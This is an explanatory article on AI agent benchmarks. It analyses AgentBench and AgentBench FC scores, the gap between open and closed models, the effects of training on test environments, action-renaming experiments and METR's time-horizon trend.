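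The table shows results for the largest model, including versions trained on only one kind of data. "Seen" means new tasks from the six training environments. "Unseen" means the card game and five environments from other benchmarks, such as simulated science experiments. General tests cover knowledge, maths, programming and conversation. The scores use this study's own averages, so they are not comparable with AgentBench's overall scores.

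| Model | Seen | Unseen | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Trained on general conversations only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Trained on agent transcripts only | 2.47 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| AgentLM-70B (both) | 2.55 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4 | 2.75 | 2.13 | 1.53 |

AgentLM-70B nearly matched GPT-4 overall in the environments it had trained on, and beat it in the household tasks, 86 to 78. In unseen environments it came close to GPT-3.5 but was well behind GPT-4. Its scores in the training environments are therefore a poor measure of general ability, and the same caution applies to the scores of small open models that researchers later trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning.

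The version trained on general conversations, without agent transcripts, is the most informative about the cause of the gap. That training raised the score from 0.27 to 0.99 in the AgentBench environments and almost doubled it in the unseen ones. This is better evidence for the value of alignment data than the Vicuna comparison. It also suggests that much of Llama-2-70B's weakness came from how it responded rather than what it could work out. Zeng and colleagues' error analysis fits this explanation, as they found fewer invalid actions and repetitions after training. In one knowledge-graph task, the original model had answered an error message by telling the user to write the missing function.

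The study also helps explain why the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 had equal AgentBench scores. Before the extra training, the 70B model was clearly more capable, solving 54.7% of a set of school maths problems compared with 37.5% for the 13B model. After the training, its score in unseen environments rose by 176%, compared with 57% for the 13B model. Poor instruction following is therefore a more likely reason for the equal scores than too little initial training. In the smaller models, however, training on agent transcripts as well as general conversations gave almost no improvement in unseen environments over training on general conversations alone.

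The size of the improvement is less certain, because Zeng and colleagues' starting scores are much lower than AgentBench's final ones. For example, they gave Llama-2-70B 0.2 in web browsing, while AgentBench gives it 19.0. Using AgentBench's scores in Zeng and colleagues' formula would raise the starting score for the six environments from 0.27 to 0.75. Training would then have multiplied the score by about 3.4 instead of 9.

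### The gap in 2026

A gap between closed and open models remains on newer and longer tasks. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 138 tasks, such as building a game or researching a company. Every closed model beat every open one, as in AgentBench. The five closed models averaged 48.4% and the four open ones 32.1%. GPT-5.2 led with 56.5%. GLM-4.6, from a line that had become open by then, scored highest among the open models, at 38.6%.

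Li and colleagues grouped the tasks into 32 scenarios, which they estimate take about 90 tool calls and a million tokens each. Scripts or other AI models score each task by the share of its criteria that the work meets. When a score is below 60%, a simulated user explains which criteria the model missed and lets it try again. With at most one round of feedback, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6 both had a pass rate of 28.1%. With at most two, GPT-5.2 reached 53.1% and GLM-4.6 reached 37.5%, so they differed mostly in how well they used feedback.

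Subtracting AgencyBench's gap from AgentBench's would not show how much open models have caught up, because AgentBench's gap of 1.64 is in multiples of an average score, while AgencyBench's 16.3 is in percentage points. Comparing the ratios (4.2 to 1 in AgentBench and 1.5 to 1 in AgencyBench) would not show it either, because AgencyBench gives partial credit on every task and allows second tries, both of which can raise weaker models' scores. AgencyBench also compares a few leading models, including an open one with 235 billion parameters, whereas AgentBench's open group included many small ones.

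The surrounding software also affects scores. In ten of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% with Li and colleagues' program and 71.3% with the one made by Anthropic, its developer. That difference is larger than the gap between the two groups. Some open models also gained from the change, but Kimi K2 Thinking lost 5.9 points.

Newer estimates avoid some of these problems by measuring how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. The British government's AI safety institute found a similar lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models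 are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The measured gap also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. If this is because public test items end up in training data, rerunning AgentBench with today's models could also understate the gap.

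## What the scores say about the pace of progress

AgentBench measured models at a single point in time, but readers soon used its results to predict how quickly agents would improve. Measuring the pace of improvement requires at least two results on the same scale, and later versions of the benchmark do not provide comparable scores.

### The readings of 2023

Based on GPT-4's results, Liu and colleagues wrote in their October 2023 revision that top models could handle a wide range of real-world tasks, but that even GPT-4 was "not qualified as a practically usable agent". These conclusions are compatible if usefulness depends on the task. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household tasks, and the first version of the paper called it practically usable for them. It completed only 36.8% of the shell tasks and 33.7% of the database tasks, and an agent that fails about two times out of three is of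 little use to someone who has to check every answer.

In August 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19* reported that GPT-4 could solve 43% of the tasks. Extrapolating from "similar benchmarks", it suggested that agents could pass 90% within "several months or a few years", and that AI systems might then operate computers much as remote workers do. It did not name those benchmarks or show a calculation.

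The 43% probably comes from the unweighted mean of GPT-4's eight scores in the first version, which is 43.7. Weighting the scores by the number of items in each environment gives 40.0. Only four of the scores were success or win rates. The other four, from environments with 627 of the 1,141 items, included credit for partial results, so neither average is the share of tasks solved.

The published scores imply that GPT-4 fully solved between about 18% and 38% of the test's tasks. The lower limit comes from the four success and win rates, which imply about 203 completed tasks even if GPT-4 finished nothing elsewhere. The upper limit adds the most it could have finished in the other environments. In the knowledge-graph, puzzle and shopping environments, the share of perfect results cannot be higher than the average score, and in web browsing even the best models finished fewer than 10% of whole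 tasks.

The early end of the forecast did not come true. The 2024 version of AgentBench added Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released seven months after the newsletter, and GPT-4 still led with a plain mean of 49.1. The later end is harder to check because the benchmark changed.

### AgentBench FC

Liu and colleagues released a new version, AgentBench FC (function calling), on 10 October 2025. Models now act through structured calls instead of free text. It keeps the household, database, knowledge-graph, shell and shopping environments and drops the card game, the puzzles and web browsing.

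*AGENTRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large set of results. Its team, from Tsinghua and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), overlapped with AgentBench's. They ran every task four times at a temperature of 0.8 and reported the average, a clear improvement on the single attempts of 2023. The standard deviation between runs never exceeded 4.1 points for any model in any environment.

The table shows some of these results next to GPT-4's scores from the 2024 version of AgentBench. The last two columns show the scores of the open model Qwen2.5-32B before and after Zhang and colleagues trained it on the five environments.

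| Environment | GPT-4 (2024 version) | GPT-4o (FC) | GPT-5 (FC) | Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking (FC) | Qwen2.5-32B (FC) | Qwen2.5-32B, trained (FC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 78.0 | 28.3 | 65.4 | 69.0 | 32.1 | 94.5 |
| Database | 32.0 | 54.3 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 49.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 33.8 | 77.0 |
| Operating system | 42.4 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 51.7 |
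| Web shopping | 61.1 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 | 58.6 |
| **Mean** | **54.5** | **39.6** | **52.2** | **58.2** | **37.2** | **70.4** |

More than two years after the forecast, the best prompted model averaged 58.2% and the best trained model 70.4% on five of the original eight environments. The only scores above 90% were the trained models' scores on household tasks. These results predate the models of 2026, and a later result could still fit the forecast's vague "a few years". Steel.dev's AgentBench leaderboard also ranks the 70.4% result first, but it relies on submissions, so newer models may be missing.

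Comparisons within AgentBench FC show progress. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 39.6%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, averaged 52.2%. The improvement was uneven, and GPT-5 did slightly worse on the shell tasks. Some other results are odd. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 59.8% on the knowledge graph tasks, but only 38.2% when it could reason at length before acting.

### Why the two versions do not form one series

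GPT-4 averaged 54.5 over the five remaining environments in the 2024 version, higher than GPT-5's 52.2 in the new one. On household tasks, which involve finding and moving objects in a described room, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, GPT-4o 28.3% and GPT-5 65.4%. Changes to the test explain the lower scores much better than the possibility that OpenAI's models got worse at these tasks and had not recovered two years later.

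The new system prompt for the household environment contains only instructions, without the solved example of the original. Zhang and colleagues also warn the model in the prompt that any action outside the list is illegal, so they have probably stopped replacing invalid actions with the closest permitted one. Omitting the example can matter a great deal. Even after training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could not produce valid function calls in this environment without a demonstration, and Zhang and colleagues gave it one.

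The household tasks are also different. Four runs on the original 50 tasks would make 200 attempts, so every average would be a multiple of 0.5. GPT-4o's 28.3 and GPT-5's 65.4 are not, so the new version uses a different number of tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe their new training data and the function-call format, but not how they changed the test items.

In web shopping, a change of metric probably explains much of the drop. GPT-4's 61.1 was an average reward, which gave partial credit. Zhang and colleagues call their results success rates and mark a few shopping scores from older studies as rewards, so their own shopping scores presumably count only purchases that meet the whole request. One of the older scores belongs to AgentLM-70B, which Zeng and colleagues trained on AgentBench transcripts in 2023. AgentLM-70B's average of 51.4 in the new table therefore mixes two metrics and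 is not comparable with GPT-5's 52.2.

It isn't possible to say how much each change contributed without running at least one old model on both versions, and none of the prompted models in the 2025 results appears in the 2024 results. A single correction factor would not work either, because the database scores rose while the household and shopping scores fell.

### Training on the test environments

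Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to train agents, not to compare existing ones. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one, with a penalty of 0.2 for exceeding the limits on turns or length. The household and shopping environments came with their own training tasks. For the other three, the team generated new tasks with the help of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and added an existing collection of database questions.

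Even the smallest trained model, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 60.0%, ahead of both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking. But like AgentLM, it had been trained in the test environments, while the commercial models were given only instructions, plus a demonstration for the knowledge graph.

Much of the improvement came from learning to bring attempts to a normal end. On household tasks, training raised the share of attempts that the 14-billion-parameter model ended normally from 7.0% to 92.6%, and its success rate from 8.7% to 91.5%. When asked to put a saltshaker in a drawer, the untrained model failed four times because it attempted actions without calling the required function and kept returning to the cabinets. The trained model succeeded all four times. It called the function correctly and had learned to search the countertops first, where saltshakers tend to be in this simulator.

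To test how far such skills carry over, Zhang and colleagues trained five copies of the 14-billion-parameter model, each on a different environment. The copy trained on household tasks scored 89.7% there but 15.9% in shopping, slightly below the untrained model's 17.6%. The copy trained on shopping completed no household tasks. Some skills did carry over, however, perhaps including the function-call format, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that training on one environment fails to generalise is too sweeping. On the shell tasks, the untrained model scored 26.0%, while the four copies trained on other environments scored between 33.7% and 43.1%. The copy trained on databases even beat the one trained on the shell, which scored 39.8%.

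An outside test, BFCL-v3, gives a better idea of the general improvement. It is a version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly. The 32-billion-parameter model's average on AgentBench FC rose by 33.2 points with training, but its overall score on BFCL-v3 rose only from 59.9 to 61.4. Its BFCL-v3 score on tasks with several turns rose from 16.2 to 19.2.

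### Learning the task or the interface

A trained agent could get the same high score on the ordinary test by understanding what each action does or by memorising which words to write. In February 2026, Gu, Li and colleagues tried to separate the two in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* by renaming the actions, for example from "click" to "press". They did not change the tasks, the effects of the actions or the descriptions of what each one does. In a second variant, they used meaningless symbols as names.

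They tested models in six environments from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, a similar collection. The trained models learned by imitating transcripts of successful agents. They included Zeng and colleagues' AgentLM models and several newer ones that Gu and colleagues trained on AgentGym transcripts. The table shows the shopping results. The last two rows come from AgentGym's version of the environment and are not comparable with the others.

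| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-13B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on AgentGym | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

AgentLM lost nearly all of its ability to do the shopping task when the buttons were renamed. In one AgentGym transcript, a trained agent kept writing "click" even after the environment returned an instruction to use "press". Models without agent training mostly still performed well, although GPT-5-mini's performance also dropped sharply when the names were symbols, so that variant may be harder in itself.

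The trained Qwen3-8B, by contrast, kept most of its improvement, so imitation can evidently teach more than the wording. The result also varies by environment. On AgentGym's household tasks, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5% to 55.0% with the original names. In two tests with new names, the trained model scored 44.0% and 36.0%, while the untrained model scored 49.0% and 45.0%. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names more when they have to learn many actions from few examples.

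In a second experiment, the agents could use either the old or the new name for each action. Gu and colleagues then calculated how strongly each agent preferred the old names, with 1 meaning no preference. On AgentBench's household tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 0.96 and AgentLM-13B scored 15.5. On the shopping tasks, however, AgentLM-13B scored 1.00, although its performance there had collapsed when the actions were renamed. Either memorised names do not fully explain the collapse, or the agent made few valid calls of any kind. The formula adds 1 to the counts of old and new names, so an agent that used neither would also score 1.

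These experiments show that a rise in an AgentBench score after training can be almost worthless outside the exact test program. They do not show how the AgentRL models would react to new names, because those models learned by trial and error rather than imitation. Even without training, results depend on the set-up. GPT-3.5 completed 45% of the household tasks in Gu and colleagues' tests and 16% in AgentBench's own. Gu and colleagues list 50 household tasks, but their AgentBench scores on them are all multiples of 5, which suggests that they used 20.

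### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed a measure specifically to track progress over several years. In March 2025 its researchers proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), because they considered the real-world meaning of benchmark scores unclear. They first timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed:

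chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks, and estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Calculating from the one-hour and 27-hour figures alone would give a doubling time of 4.2 months, but those figures come from different sets of tasks.

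The time horizon avoids several of AgentBench's problems. Unlike AgentBench's overall score, it does not depend on which other models the researchers tested. Its unit, time, also has a meaning outside the test, and researchers can add longer tasks when models master the old ones. Comparing the two measures casts doubt on AgentBench FC's absolute scores. The best model of March 2025 completed half of the software tasks that took experts about an hour, yet GPT-5, released five months later, scored 34.5% on shell tasks that need about eight commands. Strict checkers and unclear questions may explain part of that low score.

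METR's tasks also became too easy. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best models had nearly exhausted the earlier set. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had estimated the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, but in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her January prediction.

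The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

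A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Among tasks that take a human between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

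The 27-hour figure also covers only tasks with checkable answers. Models improve fastest on such tasks, partly because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. For its November update, METR tested models on tasks that call for judgement as well, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on these too. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
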